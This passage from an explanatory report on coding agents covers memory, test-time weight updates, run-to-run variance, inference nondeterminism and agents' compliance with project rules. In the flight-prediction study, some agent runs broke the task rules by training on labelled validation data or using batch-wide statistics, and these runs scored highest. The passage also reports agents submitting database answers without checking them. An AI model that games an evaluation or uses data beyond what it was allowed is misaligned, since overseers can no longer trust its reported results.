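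The file included the instruction to build before testing but didn't describe the error that results from skipping the build. An agent that skipped it saw an error about failing to import a package, even though the package was there, and had to work out that the compiled files were missing. Dolezal suggests saving the error with its explanation so that a later agent recognises the problem. A script that always builds before testing would be even more reliable, since it doesn't depend on the agent remembering anything.

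Dolezal, who works for Dosu, a company that sells shared memory for agents, did not test whether saved explanations reduce the number of failures. Dolezal did check an earlier set of memory pages that Dosu produced, and found incorrect file paths and a claim that its cited source did not support. Errors like these can leave an agent with a false fact where it would otherwise have had none.

### Learning in the weights

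All the systems described so far save text and feed it back to a model whose weights stay fixed. An agent could instead update its weights as it works. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) counts 87 papers on this idea and describes the field as growing fast. For coding agents, updating weights is not yet a working alternative to written notes.

*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches directly, using Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on tasks from four environments. One environment consisted of 22 bug reports for xarray, a Python library for scientific data. The agent worked through the tasks one at a time and was scored on each before it could learn from that task, so any gain had to come from earlier tasks.

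In the text-based version, the harness put transcripts and test results from the agent's past attempts into its context. In the weight-based version, the agent made 16 attempts at a task, and training then made it more likely to repeat choices from the better attempts. The changes went into an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the model. The table shows the best variant of each approach.

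| Approach | Success on xarray | Average over four environments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No learning | 13.4% | 28.8% |
| Weight updates only | 21.8% | 37.0% |
| Past attempts in context only | 39.4% | 49.4% |
| Both | 39.9% | 51.6% |

Putting past attempts in context helped far more than updating the weights, and on xarray, combining the two was no better than context alone, within the margin of error. The gain from context was also much larger than the gains in the other memory tests. One likely reason is that the small model often ran out of turns before submitting a fix, so saving steps also raised its success rate. The transcripts also included test results, so the agent could see which of its earlier attempts had worked.

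Weight updates did help in one way. On a set of database tasks, the agent with past attempts in its context increasingly submitted answers without running any queries to check them. Adding weight updates largely restored the checking, and the agent still used what it had learned about its environments. Mirtaheri and colleagues suggest that such training can teach an agent to use its memory more carefully.

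The training needs 16 attempts at every task and reliable tests to score them. A developer who asks for one fix in an old payroll system can provide neither. *One Rollout Is All You Get* (2026) avoids both requirements by training on a single attempt and using other models to judge it. On web tasks, agents trained this way did better than agents using either of two text-memory methods. But every task came up three times, and the paper doesn't claim that the result settles which approach is better.

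Changing the weights also causes problems after training. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) points out that a company's tests, security reviews and approvals all refer to one exact set of weights. An agent that updated its weights after every bug fix would soon be running a model that nobody had approved. Mistakes would also be harder to undo, because resetting an adapter erases everything the agent has learned, whereas someone can delete a wrong note and keep the others.

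## The same agent run many times on the same task

An agent given the same bug report twice, with the same code, model and settings, may produce a working fix the first time and a broken one the second. Many of the experiments described so far, including Valente's tests of Ark and Lewis's comparison of two harnesses, ran each task only once. The reliability of their results depends on how much identical runs differ.

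### Pass@k and pass^k

Suppose an agent fixes a certain bug in 80% of its runs, and each run is independent of the others. Pass@1, the chance that one run succeeds, is then 80%. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all *k* succeed. If *p* is the chance of success in one run, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ and pass^k = *p*ᵏ.

With five runs, pass@5 is 1 − 0.2⁵, or 99.97%, and pass^5 is 0.8⁵, or 33%. Pass@5 matters to a developer who can recognise a good fix and discard the rest, and pass^5 to a company that runs the agent unattended every night.

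Researchers don't know *p*, so they estimate both measures from repeated runs. If 8 of 10 runs succeed, there are 252 possible groups of five runs, and 56 of them contain only successes, so the estimate for pass^5 is 22%. Every group contains at least one success, because only two runs failed, so the estimate for pass@5 is 100%. These estimates are rough for a single task, but the errors tend to average out over a benchmark with hundreds of tasks.

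### 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) conducted the largest study of this variation, *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They tested three open models: Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE (a version of Qwen3-32B with further training for coding agents) and the larger Devstral-2. They ran each model in two harnesses, the minimal nano-agent and the fuller R2E-Gym, which DeepSWE's developers had used to train it. They tested each combination at the temperature the model's developers recommend and at temperature 0. Each of the twelve set-ups ran ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 runs. The table shows five of the set-ups.

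| Model and harness | Temperature | Average score | Lowest and highest of ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9% | 21.4% and 26.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0 | 22.3% | 19.8% and 25.2% |
| DeepSWE, nano-agent | 1.0 | 31.4% | 28.8% and 32.4% |
| DeepSWE, nano-agent | 0 | 20.4% | 18.2% and 21.4% |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 0.2 | 63.5% | 61.8% and 65.0% |

In each of the twelve set-ups, the lowest and highest scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Temperature 0, which should make a model produce the same output every time, did not reduce the variation. It also lowered DeepSWE's score in nano-agent by 11 points, while Devstral-2's score stayed about the same.

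An agent's total score varies much less between runs than its result on any one task, because lucky and unlucky outcomes partly cancel over 500 tasks. A developer with one bug to fix therefore faces more uncertainty than the variation in the total score suggests. DeepSWE's score in R2E-Gym, at its recommended temperature, had a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If tasks succeed or fail independently, the variance of the score is the average of *p*(1 − *p*) over the tasks, divided by 500, where *p* is the agent's probability of solving a given task. Two runs disagree on a task with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), so on average they would disagree on 2 × 500 × 0.015², or about 22%, of the tasks.

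In the same set-up, DeepSWE's pass@1 was 34.4%, its pass@5 was 52.9% and its pass^5 was 15.5%. If every task had the same 34.4% chance of success, pass@5 would be 88% and pass^5 only 0.5%. The real figures are much closer together because DeepSWE solves some tasks almost every time and many others almost never. In a typical set of five runs, it solved 15.5% of the tasks every time, failed 47.1% every time, and had mixed results on the remaining 37.4%. Devstral-2 in nano-agent was more consistent, with mixed results on 27.1%.

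Runs of the same task usually diverged within the first 1% of their tokens. DeepSWE's runs in nano-agent typically diverged at the fifth token at temperature 1.0 and at the 56th at temperature 0. In one Django task, the agent had to add a way to loop over the pages of a paginated list. Two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning. Then one proposed searching for the relevant class, and the other proposed checking the Django source code. The first run searched a single file, added the new method in the wrong place and broke the file's syntax. The second searched a whole directory, studied the code more carefully and solved the task.

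Bjarnason and colleagues present this as a small difference in wording that grew into a failure. The two runs did diverge at that token, but the first might have succeeded if it had placed the method correctly a few steps later. To show that the wording mattered, someone would have to continue the run from each wording many times and compare the success rates.

The study also gives a way to judge published results. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference *d* between two agents at the usual 5% significance level, each agent needs about

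*n* = 16*s*² / *d*²

runs of the whole benchmark, where *s* is the standard deviation between runs. With *s* at 1.5 points, the median in this study, a difference of 5 points takes two runs of each agent, 2 points takes nine and 1 point takes 36. Large effects need no such effort. Devstral-2 scored 63.5% in nano-agent and 34.9% in R2E-Gym, a gap that a single run of each would have revealed.

By this standard, some small differences in the literature mean little. For example, Mehtiyev and Assunção found a 0.9-point gap between two harnesses running Claude Opus 4.5, which is four or five tasks out of 500. The harnesses had different outcomes on about 35 tasks, and if chance decided each of those, a gap of six tasks in either direction would not be unusual.

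### 52 runs of each pairing on one task

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran agents many times on a single task and measured how good each result was, whereas a benchmark score counts only the tasks an agent passed. Each agent received a working program that predicts which US flights will leave at least 15 minutes late, and had to improve its predictions. It could train on 100,000 flights from 2005 and check its progress on another 100,000 from 2006. The final score came from a further million 2006 flights that no agent saw. It is the chance that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The original program scored 0.7148.

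In their main experiment, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka paired each of three agents (pi, OpenCode and Hermes) with each of two open models (GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash). They ran each of the six pairings 52 times with the same instructions, data, computing budget and type of machine. The averages below exclude runs that broke the task's rules.

| Agent and model | Runs within the rules | Average | Standard deviation | Best |
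| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| pi, GLM | 52 | 0.7361 | 0.0104 | 0.7597 |
| Hermes, GLM | 47 | 0.7379 | 0.0112 | 0.7590 |
| OpenCode, GLM | 51 | 0.7400 | 0.0097 | 0.7596 |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek | 52 | 0.7403 | 0.0096 | 0.7578 |
| Hermes, DeepSeek | 49 | 0.7441 | 0.0109 | 0.7663 |
| pi, DeepSeek | 51 | 0.7456 | 0.0125 | 0.7695 |

The best and worst averages differ by 0.0095, which is less than the typical standard deviation within one pairing, 0.0107. Retraining the same finished program changed its score by only about 0.0002, so almost all of the variation within a pairing comes from the agents writing better programs in some runs than in others.

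Averaging three runs of each agent isn't enough to rank two agents reliably on the same model. The difference between two three-run averages has a standard deviation of 0.0107 × √(2/3), or 0.0087, while the largest real gap between two agents on the same model was 0.0053. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared every possible set of three runs from one agent with every set from another on the same model, the weaker agent came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. By the formula above, detecting the 0.0053 gap takes about 66 runs of each agent, and detecting even the gap between the best and worst pairings takes about 20.

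The experiment could detect the larger effect of changing the model. In a further 156 runs, the same agents used the full GLM-5.3 instead of the Flash version, and the average score rose by 0.0091, about seven times the standard error of the increase. A team that tried each model once would still have had a 28% chance of seeing the smaller Flash version score higher. The gain was 0.0152 with pi but only 0.0055 with OpenCode, so a ranking of agents on one model may not hold on another.

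### Keeping the best result

Three runs are enough to get a better program, though too few to tell which agent is better. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka calculated what would happen if a team ran an agent several times, rejected any program that broke the rules, and kept the one that scored best on the 2006 data the agent was allowed to use.

| Attempts | Median score on hidden flights | Score at the 5th percentile | Score at the 95th percentile |
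| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.7412 | 0.7220 | 0.7587 |
| 3 | 0.7493 | 0.7355 | 0.7641 |
| 10 | 0.7548 | 0.7460 | 0.7663 |

Making three attempts gained 0.0081 (95% confidence interval 0.0063 to 0.0098), nearly as much as switching to the larger model did. Extra attempts mainly protect against a bad run, since the 5th percentile rises faster than the 95th.

Choosing a program is easier than ranking agents because it only requires comparing finished programs, and a test on 100,000 flights measures each one precisely. The programs ranked almost the same on the visible data as on the hidden flights (rank correlation 0.99). Ranking two agents requires estimating how each would do on average over future runs, and three past runs provide little evidence of that, even if they are scored precisely.

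Ten of the 312 runs broke the rules, and those ten included the seven highest scores in the study. In five, the program trained on the labelled 2006 flights, which the agent was supposed to use only for checking. These runs scored between 0.7855 and 0.8293, while the best run within the rules scored 0.7695. The hidden flights also came from 2006, so these programs may really have predicted better, because they trained on twice as many labelled examples as the rules allowed, half of them from the right year. In the other five, the program calculated statistics from the whole batch of flights it was scoring, so its prediction for one flight depended on which others were in the batch.

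A team that picks the highest-scoring attempt therefore tends to pick one that broke the rules, if there is one. At the average violation rate of 3.2%, about 9% of groups of three attempts and about 28% of groups of ten include at least one violation. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka recommend making violations impossible where they can. An agent can't train on labels if a separate service holds them and returns only a score.

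Much of the gain was also specific to the year. On flights from 2007, the agents' programs kept only a third of their improvement over the original program. The larger model and the three-attempt method still did better, but by a smaller margin.

Three attempts normally cost three times as much as one, but the choice of agent can affect the cost more. In a smaller comparison on one endpoint, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimated that a run cost $0.08 with pi and $1.86 with Claude Code on the same model. Pi was cheaper mainly because the server could reuse more of its earlier work.

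For bug fixes in a legacy codebase, the obstacle is choosing among the attempts. DeepSWE's pass@5 of 52.9% counts a task as solved if any of five patches passes the benchmark's hidden tests. A developer without those tests has five patches and no sure way to tell which one works. Ark's incomplete rename, for example, passed every test the agent could see. Where tests are few, the benefit of repeated attempts depends on how well someone can review the patches.

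### Variation in newer models

Both studies used open models, and the ones Bjarnason and colleagues used are small or old by current standards. Stronger models also vary from run to run. In *EvoWeb*, Nukrai, Alon and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build 32 web applications and extend each through a series of ten requests. They ran seven commercial models three times each.

| Model | Average grade (0 to 1) | Standard deviation |
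| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.694 | 0.004 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.622 | 0.007 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.608 | 0.023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.607 | 0.028 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.488 | 0.032 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.377 | 0.014 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.277 | 0.043 |

Fable 5 had both the highest grade and the smallest variation, but three runs are too few to measure a standard deviation well. One unlucky step near the start can also change the grade a great deal, because the grading method assumes that some users give up after a poor result. An agent that half fails the first of ten requests and completes the rest perfectly gets 0.50, but it gets 0.95 if it half fails only the last one.

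GPT-6 Astra's scores vary by a similar amount on a different kind of work. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li et al., 2026) gave agents eight hours to speed up each of 32 scientific programs and scored them by the share of running time they saved. Astra scored 47.2% in its first run, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points over three runs. Tencent's Hy4-Preview scored 45.2%, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The order of those two is uncertain, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 67.4% in its only run, which is too far ahead to be luck.

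A steady average can conceal a lot of variation on individual tasks. Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLens*, ran GLM-5.1 five times on 16 programming scenarios in Java. Each scenario came in two versions, one with a relaxed simulated user and one with a rude one. The overall quality score, out of 100, averaged 67.3 with a standard deviation of only 0.9. But automatic checks of the finished work gave this picture for the 32 cases:

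| Runs passed, out of five | Cases |
| --- | --- |
| 5 | 15 |
| 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 |
| 1 | 3 |
| 0 | 1 |

By these checks, pass@1 is 72.5%, pass@5 is 97% and pass^5 is 47%. Of the 32 cases, 16 had mixed results, though Podivilov and colleagues describe the variation as concentrated in a small set of unstable cases. They chose GLM-5.1 because it was a mid-range model that would reveal this instability, so a stronger model would probably have fewer mixed cases on the same tasks.

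Better models should become more consistent on any fixed set of tasks, because the variance *p*(1 − *p*) is greatest when the success rate *p* is 50% and shrinks as *p* approaches 100%. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time passes five runs in a row about 95% of the time. But developers then give better models harder tasks, where the success rate may be near 50% again.

### Where the differences come from

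Sampling is the most obvious source of differences between runs, since software draws each token at random from the model's probabilities. A temperature of *T* raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales them to add up to one. If two tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40%, a temperature of 0.5 makes them 69% and 31%. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most likely token, so sampling can't explain the differences that remain.

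Rounding explains many of them. Computers store numbers like these with a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of addition. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ changes nothing, because 0.1 is too small to affect any stored digit. So (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

Many models use a 16-bit format called bfloat16, where the effect appears with much more ordinary numbers. Just above 1, the values it can store are about 0.0078 apart. Adding 0.0016 to 1 and then adding 0.0027 leaves the total at 1, because each step rounds down. Adding 0.0016 and 0.0027 first gives 0.0043, and adding that to 1 rounds up to 1.0078.

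The order of addition changes because a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch varies. With a large batch, each core of the graphics chip (GPU) can add up a whole sum by itself, but with a small one, the software may split a sum among several cores to keep them busy and then add the partial results. The same request can therefore produce slightly different numbers depending on how many other people are using the server.

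Horace He set out this explanation in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). The common operations for running a model don't depend on which core finishes first, although many engineers had assumed that this determined the order of additions. He tested the assumption by multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, and the results were identical to the last bit. A server that received the same set of requests again would return the same answers, but no single user controls what everyone else sends.

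To see the effect on text, Thinking Machines Lab asked a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different answers. All of them matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Thinking Machines Lab then replaced the arithmetic routines with versions that add in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. Since the weights and the question had stayed the same, the earlier differences came from the order of addition.

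Such small errors matter when two tokens are almost equally likely. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The software picked a different word in each run, so every later token depended on a different text.

Yuan and colleagues ran four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters at temperature 0 in twelve configurations, combining two types of GPU, two GPU counts (two or four) and three batch sizes. Across these configurations, one reasoning model's score on a mathematics contest had a standard deviation of 9 points, and its answer length had a standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens. The contest has only 30 problems, so 9 points is equivalent to fewer than three problems. On a set of easy programming problems, the same model's score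 had a standard deviation of 1.7 points.

Repeating the tests with a 32-bit format, which stores many more digits, almost eliminated the variation. On another mathematics test, the share of problems on which the configurations gave different answers fell from over 90% to 2.2%.

Rounding probably also started most of the differences that Bjarnason and colleagues saw at temperature 0. The two runs of the Django task diverged in the model's first reply, before the agent had called any tool, so nothing in the agent's environment could have caused the divergence. Rounding is more likely to change a token in a longer run. Even if only one token in 10,000 is close enough to a tie for rounding to change it, a run of 10,000 tokens has a 63% chance of containing at least one such change.

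A hosted model can also change between runs. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka fixed each agent's version and each model's name, but the hosting company can replace the software behind that name, or send requests to different machines, without telling anyone. They saw no sign of this in the 156 runs with GLM-5.3, where the first and second halves had the same average to four decimal places.

The choice of host can affect an agent's score even if nothing changes over time. In *AgentLens*, GLM-5.1 scored 67.3 on the developers' own machines but 60.6 through OpenRouter. This 6.7-point gap is large for a score with a standard deviation of 0.9, although Podivilov and colleagues ran the OpenRouter version only once. They also found that Kimi K2.6 came last mainly because OpenRouter misread the format of its tool calls. When the calls got through, the agent usually used its tools successfully.

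Finally, an agent's environment can differ between runs. Tests can time out on a busy machine, and a command can return files in a different order. When Liu and colleagues re-scored the same *Accelerate Bench* programs, an agent's score changed by about 1.5 points only because the programs' running times varied slightly. Podivilov and colleagues traced one bad run to a fault in their harness, which crashed when two tool calls ran at once.

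None of these studies measured how much each source contributes to a coding agent's variation. Running an agent on a server that always returns the same output for the same input would show the environment's share, because any difference between runs would have to start with a tool.

### Deterministic serving and its cost

vLLM and SGLang, two popular open-source programs for running models, now offer an option to return the same output for the same input. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* lists support for recent NVIDIA GPUs and some AMD and Intel chips. SGLang builds on routines from Thinking Machines Lab, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). A company that runs an open model on its own machines can turn the option on, but one that pays for a hosted model depends on what the provider offers.

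The main drawback of a fixed order of addition is that it is slower, because the fastest way to add up a sum depends on the batch size. In Thinking Machines Lab's own test, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds normally and 42 seconds with the fixed order. It can also slow down other users' requests. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a server that was handling ten ordinary requests when an eleventh arrived that needed repeatable output. The whole batch had to use the slower routines, and the server's total output fell by 56%. *LLM-42* suggests that this is why companies use deterministic serving mostly for debugging and verification.

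*CoRun* (2026) reports losses of up to 74% with the usual method and proposes one that loses less. Most fast routines give a request the same result anywhere in a batch, as long as the batch's size and shape don't change. *CoRun* therefore fills incomplete batches with padding so that the server can keep using the fast routines.

Fixing the order of addition also has limits. Different types of GPU can still give different results. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) addresses this by using only arithmetic operations that every chip must round in the same way. *Vosti* (2026) points out that the rest of the server must also behave consistently. If the program that manages saved intermediate results supplies different ones on the second run, the text will differ even though the arithmetic is the same.

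Higher precision also helps, because it makes the rounding errors so small that they rarely change a token, even though the order of addition can still vary. Using 32 bits throughout takes about twice as much memory and time as using 16. Yuan and colleagues' compromise, LayerCast, stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 only for calculations. It uses 34% less memory than the full 32-bit version, and its answers differed between configurations in fewer than 3.4% of cases.

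### Why repeatable output can still be wrong

Deterministic serving makes an agent repeat its failures as well as its successes. Take an agent that succeeds 80% of the time on each of 100 tasks. If the server always produces the same run for each task, the agent will solve about 80 tasks every time and fail the rest every time. Pass^5 rises from 33% to about 80%, even though the agent solves no more tasks on average than before. Pass@5 falls from nearly 100% to about 80%, because every later attempt is a copy of the first.

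Choosing the most likely token at each step, as temperature 0 does, also doesn't always lead to the best run, as shown by DeepSWE's 11-point loss. A developer who wants attempts that are repeatable but differ from one another can use a deterministic server at a higher temperature and give each attempt its own fixed random seed, the number that determines the random draws.

The guarantee also covers only identical inputs. If someone rephrases the bug report, or the harness adds today's date, the agent may take a completely different path. Nukrai and colleagues tested a large change of this kind by translating *EvoWeb*'s requests into five other languages while the applications stayed in English. Claude Sonnet 4.6's grade never moved by more than 0.03. Claude Haiku 4.5's fell from 0.377 in English to 0.297 in Hindi and 0.296 in Hebrew. Both drops are several times its standard deviation of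 0.014 between identical runs. GLM 5.2's grade dropped from 0.552 to 0.445 in German but rose to 0.602 in Hebrew. Nukrai and colleagues ran GLM 5.2 in English only once and give no margins of error for its translated runs, so some of that variation may be chance.

Sensitivity to wording also limits how much deterministic serving helps with experiments. If a developer adds an instruction to a project's context file, reruns a failed task and sees it succeed with nothing else changed, the instruction must have caused the success. But any other edit might have had the same effect by changing the steps the agent took. To find out whether the instruction itself helps, the developer still has to try it on many tasks or with many random seeds.

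## Project rules compared with what agents committed

A project's context file tells agents, for example, which test command to use, how to name files and which folders to leave alone. Agents break some of these rules even though the rules are still in the model's input, unlike those that compaction deletes.

*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) measures how often this happens in real projects. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues collected 621 versions of context files from 268 public repositories, along with 6,541 commits (saved sets of changes) made by GitHub Copilot, Claude Code and Codex. They matched each commit to the version of the context file in force at the time.

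### How a rule became a script

A small open model, Qwen 3.5 9B, first extracted 14,902 statements that looked like instructions. It then kept those that were explicit, required a concrete action and would leave evidence in the changed files. "Run the linter before committing" fails the last condition because the files can look the same whether or not the agent ran the linter, a program that checks code for style and common errors.

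For each rule, the model described the evidence to look for. If a rule required method names in camelCase, like `getUserName`, the evidence would be that every method name added or changed fits the pattern. A second model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, then wrote ten scripts to check for that evidence and ten pairs of invented commits, each with one commit that followed the rule and one that broke it. Voria and colleagues ran every script on every pair. They accepted a script if it judged at least two pairs correctly and a second script succeeded on at least 60% of the same pairs.

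Each accepted script ran only on real commits that touched the same file types as its test pairs, because a rule about Python names, for example, doesn't apply to a commit that edits a configuration file. Only about one in seven of the original statements reached this stage.

| Stage | Instructions left |
| --- | --- |
| Extracted from the context files | 14,902 |
| Explicit, concrete and visible in changed files | 6,552 |
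| With an accepted script | 4,123 |
| With at least one commit to check | 2,053 |

### Followed always or never

Of the 2,053 instructions, agents followed 54.4% in every applicable commit, 8.3% in some, and 37.3% in none. The average compliance rate was 59.8%.

The median instruction had three applicable commits, and 540 instructions had only one, so their result could only be 0% or 100%. But small samples don't explain the split. If agents followed every instruction 60% of the time, independently in each commit, about 9% of instructions with five commits would be always or never followed. Among the 819 instructions with at least five commits, 86% were always or never followed. Something about the instruction, the project or the script must make the outcome repeat.

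Compliance also varied with the type of instruction.

| Type of instruction | Instructions checked | Average compliance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Build and run | 62 | 69.9% |
| Implementation details | 1,022 | 63.6% |
| Documentation | 340 | 60.2% |
| Testing | 270 | 49.2% |
| Architecture | 40 | 38.2% |
| Development process | 50 | 34.0% |

Development process covers instructions such as how to format commit messages and use branches. Its low score is based on few instructions, and the difference was no longer statistically significant when Voria and colleagues excluded instructions with fewer than three commits. The gap between implementation details and testing remained significant. Copilot complied more often (66.0%) than Claude Code (52.2%) or Codex (51.2%), but the three agents worked in different projects with different rules, so these rates are not a fair ranking.

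### Faulty scripts and a missing comparison

A faulty script can also make a rule look as if agents always or never follow it. One of the researchers read 94 of the accepted scripts and found that 67 (71.3%) implemented their rule correctly. The most common fault was treating an example as a requirement. If a context file illustrated its naming rule with `user-service.ts`, the script might require that exact name and report a violation in every commit.

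If the same share of the 2,053 scripts were faulty, about 590 of them would be wrong, compared with 766 instructions that agents apparently never followed. But 62.3% of the accepted scripts reported compliance when given a commit with nothing relevant in it, so an unrelated commit that got past the file-type filter counted as a success. For this reason, Voria and colleagues call their 37.3% non-compliance figure a minimum, though they acknowledge that the hard-coded examples push it up and that they can't calculate the net effect. The figure is therefore a rough estimate that could be too high or too low.

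Old code adds another source of error because the scripts examined whole files, not just the changed lines. An agent that corrects one line in a twenty-year-old file full of non-standard names could fail the naming rule because of code it never touched.

The study also doesn't compare these agents with agents that did not have the rule. Most models would use camelCase in a TypeScript project even if the context file didn't require it, so a compliant commit can't show whether the rule had any effect. Measuring that effect requires running the same task with and without the rule.

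### Rules that oppose a model's habits

Huang, Que and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-IF*, compared rules with what models do by default. They ran tasks on nine models with the rule withheld and recorded what the models did. If at least five models agreed, they labelled the rule as matching or opposing the default. This method produced labels for 287 of the 642 rules. The other labels came from earlier hand labelling or have no recorded origin.

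They then gave 12 models 60 coding tasks, each spread over several requests, and repeated every task three times. Each task came with 25 to 35 rules, and the main test scored compliance with 256 different rules. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest score, following 85.9% of all applicable rules but only 78.6% of those that opposed the defaults. All 12 models did worse on those rules, by 5.8 points on average.

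That comparison understates the difference, because rules that oppose the models' defaults make up about half of the overall score. By a rough calculation from the published averages, the models followed about 72% of those rules and 84% of the rest. Since models would otherwise tend to break the opposing rules, the 72% rate is good evidence that written rules change what agents do.

The direction of this result is better supported than the exact percentages, because another model, GPT-5.2, helped decide 87% of the verdicts. In an earlier version of the procedure, its verdicts matched those of human reviewers 69% of the time, and replacing it with a different judge changed more than a third of the verdicts in a small sample. Among verdicts that came entirely from ordinary programs, the gap between all rules and opposing rules was 13.1 points, more than twice the overall gap.

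Models broke 20.8% of the rules that banned something or set an upper limit, and 23.8% of those that required something or set a minimum. These results don't match Gamage's suggestion that models stop following prohibitions over a session but keep following requirements. However, Huang and colleagues did not track how compliance changed during a session, so models may still have followed some prohibitions less as it went on.

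In a smaller experiment, Huang and colleagues tested whether a rule's location affects whether models follow it. They gave nine older models four pairs of contradictory rules, putting the two rules in different parts of the input and then swapping them, for a total of 916 runs. Rules in the system prompt, the project's context file and the user's message tied for the highest priority, followed by rules in tool descriptions and then rules in descriptions of skills (reusable procedures that an agent can load). Only six of the nine models reproduced this order exactly.

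Agents therefore seem to give a rule in a context file about as much weight as one in the user's message. But the experiment measured which of two conflicting rules agents follow. Most rules in a context file don't conflict with anything, and the experiment can't show how often agents follow those.

### Long projects and rules that change

Work on a codebase also continues over many requests, and users change their minds. In *MTAC-IFBench* (2026), Wen, Wang and colleagues had agents build 100 software projects, each over about seven requests. An average of 13 rules applied to each request, some from a repository file such as CLAUDE.md and others from the user's messages. The table shows the share of rules that four of the 11 models followed in Claude Code, and how often they followed every rule for a request.

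| Model | Requests 1–2 | Requests 5–6 | Requests 9–10 | Average | Every rule followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.2 | 85.8% | 77.9% | 76.1% | 80.4% | 12.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.4% | 76.8% | 76.2% | 78.6% | 8.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.6% | 67.7% | 58.2% | 71.0% | 11.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.4% | 62.5% | 49.7% | 64.7% | 1.9% |

GLM-5.2 scored highest of the 11. The poor figures in the last column result mostly from the number of rules. A model with an independent 80.4% chance of following each of 13 rules would follow all of them 6% of the time. GLM-5.2 followed all of them about twice as often, so its violations tended to cluster in certain requests.

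Compliance fell as the projects went on, by 9.7 points for GLM-5.2 and 23.4 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The longer history is one possible cause, but the list of rules probably grew too, since each request could add up to two. The mix of projects also changed, because only the longer ones reached a ninth request. Isolating the effect of history length would require giving the agent the same rules and the same request after a short history and after a long one.

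As a project continued, agents followed rules in the repository file better than rules in the user's messages. Wen and colleagues recommend keeping important rules in that file. Nobody has established why agents followed those rules better, but one reason may be that the repository rules never changed during a project, while the user's rules could.

Agents had more trouble following a rule that replaced an earlier one than a completely new rule. If a user limits functions to 40 lines in the first request and to 25 in the fourth, both limits are in the history, and Wen and colleagues suspect that the old one interferes. If so, the harness could fix this by removing the old limit. A developer could get the same result by changing the rule in the context file and starting a new session, which would load only the new limit.

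How well agents followed a rule also depended on its type. They almost always put files in the right place and used the right encoding, which is a single decision for each file. They did much worse on exact quantities, on coordinating several steps, and on keeping names consistent across a project, which requires hundreds of decisions.

### Unseen, misunderstood or traded away

*ANCHOR* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) investigates why agents break rules, using 358 tasks from 23 repositories. Each task came with about eight rules suited to it, such as reproducing a bug before fixing it or leaving a public interface unchanged. Programs and a language model checked both the finished code and the record of the agent's actions. The record allows checks of rules about process, such as running the linter, that Voria and colleagues had to leave out.

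Claude Opus 4.8 had the best results, although it ran in only one harness, the open-source agent Cline. It followed 70.1% of individual rules and passed every check on 19.0% of tasks. The second figure makes agents look worse than they are. Five engineers reviewed the rules for 50 tasks and judged 94% of the rules feasible. If the infeasible rules are spread evenly, about four tasks in ten contain at least one, and no agent could pass those tasks. Some tasks also contained two deliberately conflicting rules and specified which took priority, but an agent that correctly broke the lower-priority rule still failed the task.

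Zhu and colleagues had a language model label 20,726 failures from seven other models. The labels distinguish between rules that the agent misunderstood, set aside in favor of something else, lacked the ability to follow, or apparently never noticed. Two other labels cover partial compliance and interference by the harness.

| Label | Share of failures |
| --- | --- |
| Not perceived | 38.2% |
| Given lower priority than something else | 21.9% |
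| Partly followed | 14.5% |
| Misunderstood | 13.3% |
| Harness interference | 6.9% |
| Beyond the model's ability | 5.2% |

These labels are guesses about causes. The labelling model was given the text of the rule and the judge's reasons for deciding that the agent broke it, but no record of what happened inside the agent's model. An agent that never mentions a rule may have missed it, or the rule may have had too little influence to change the output.

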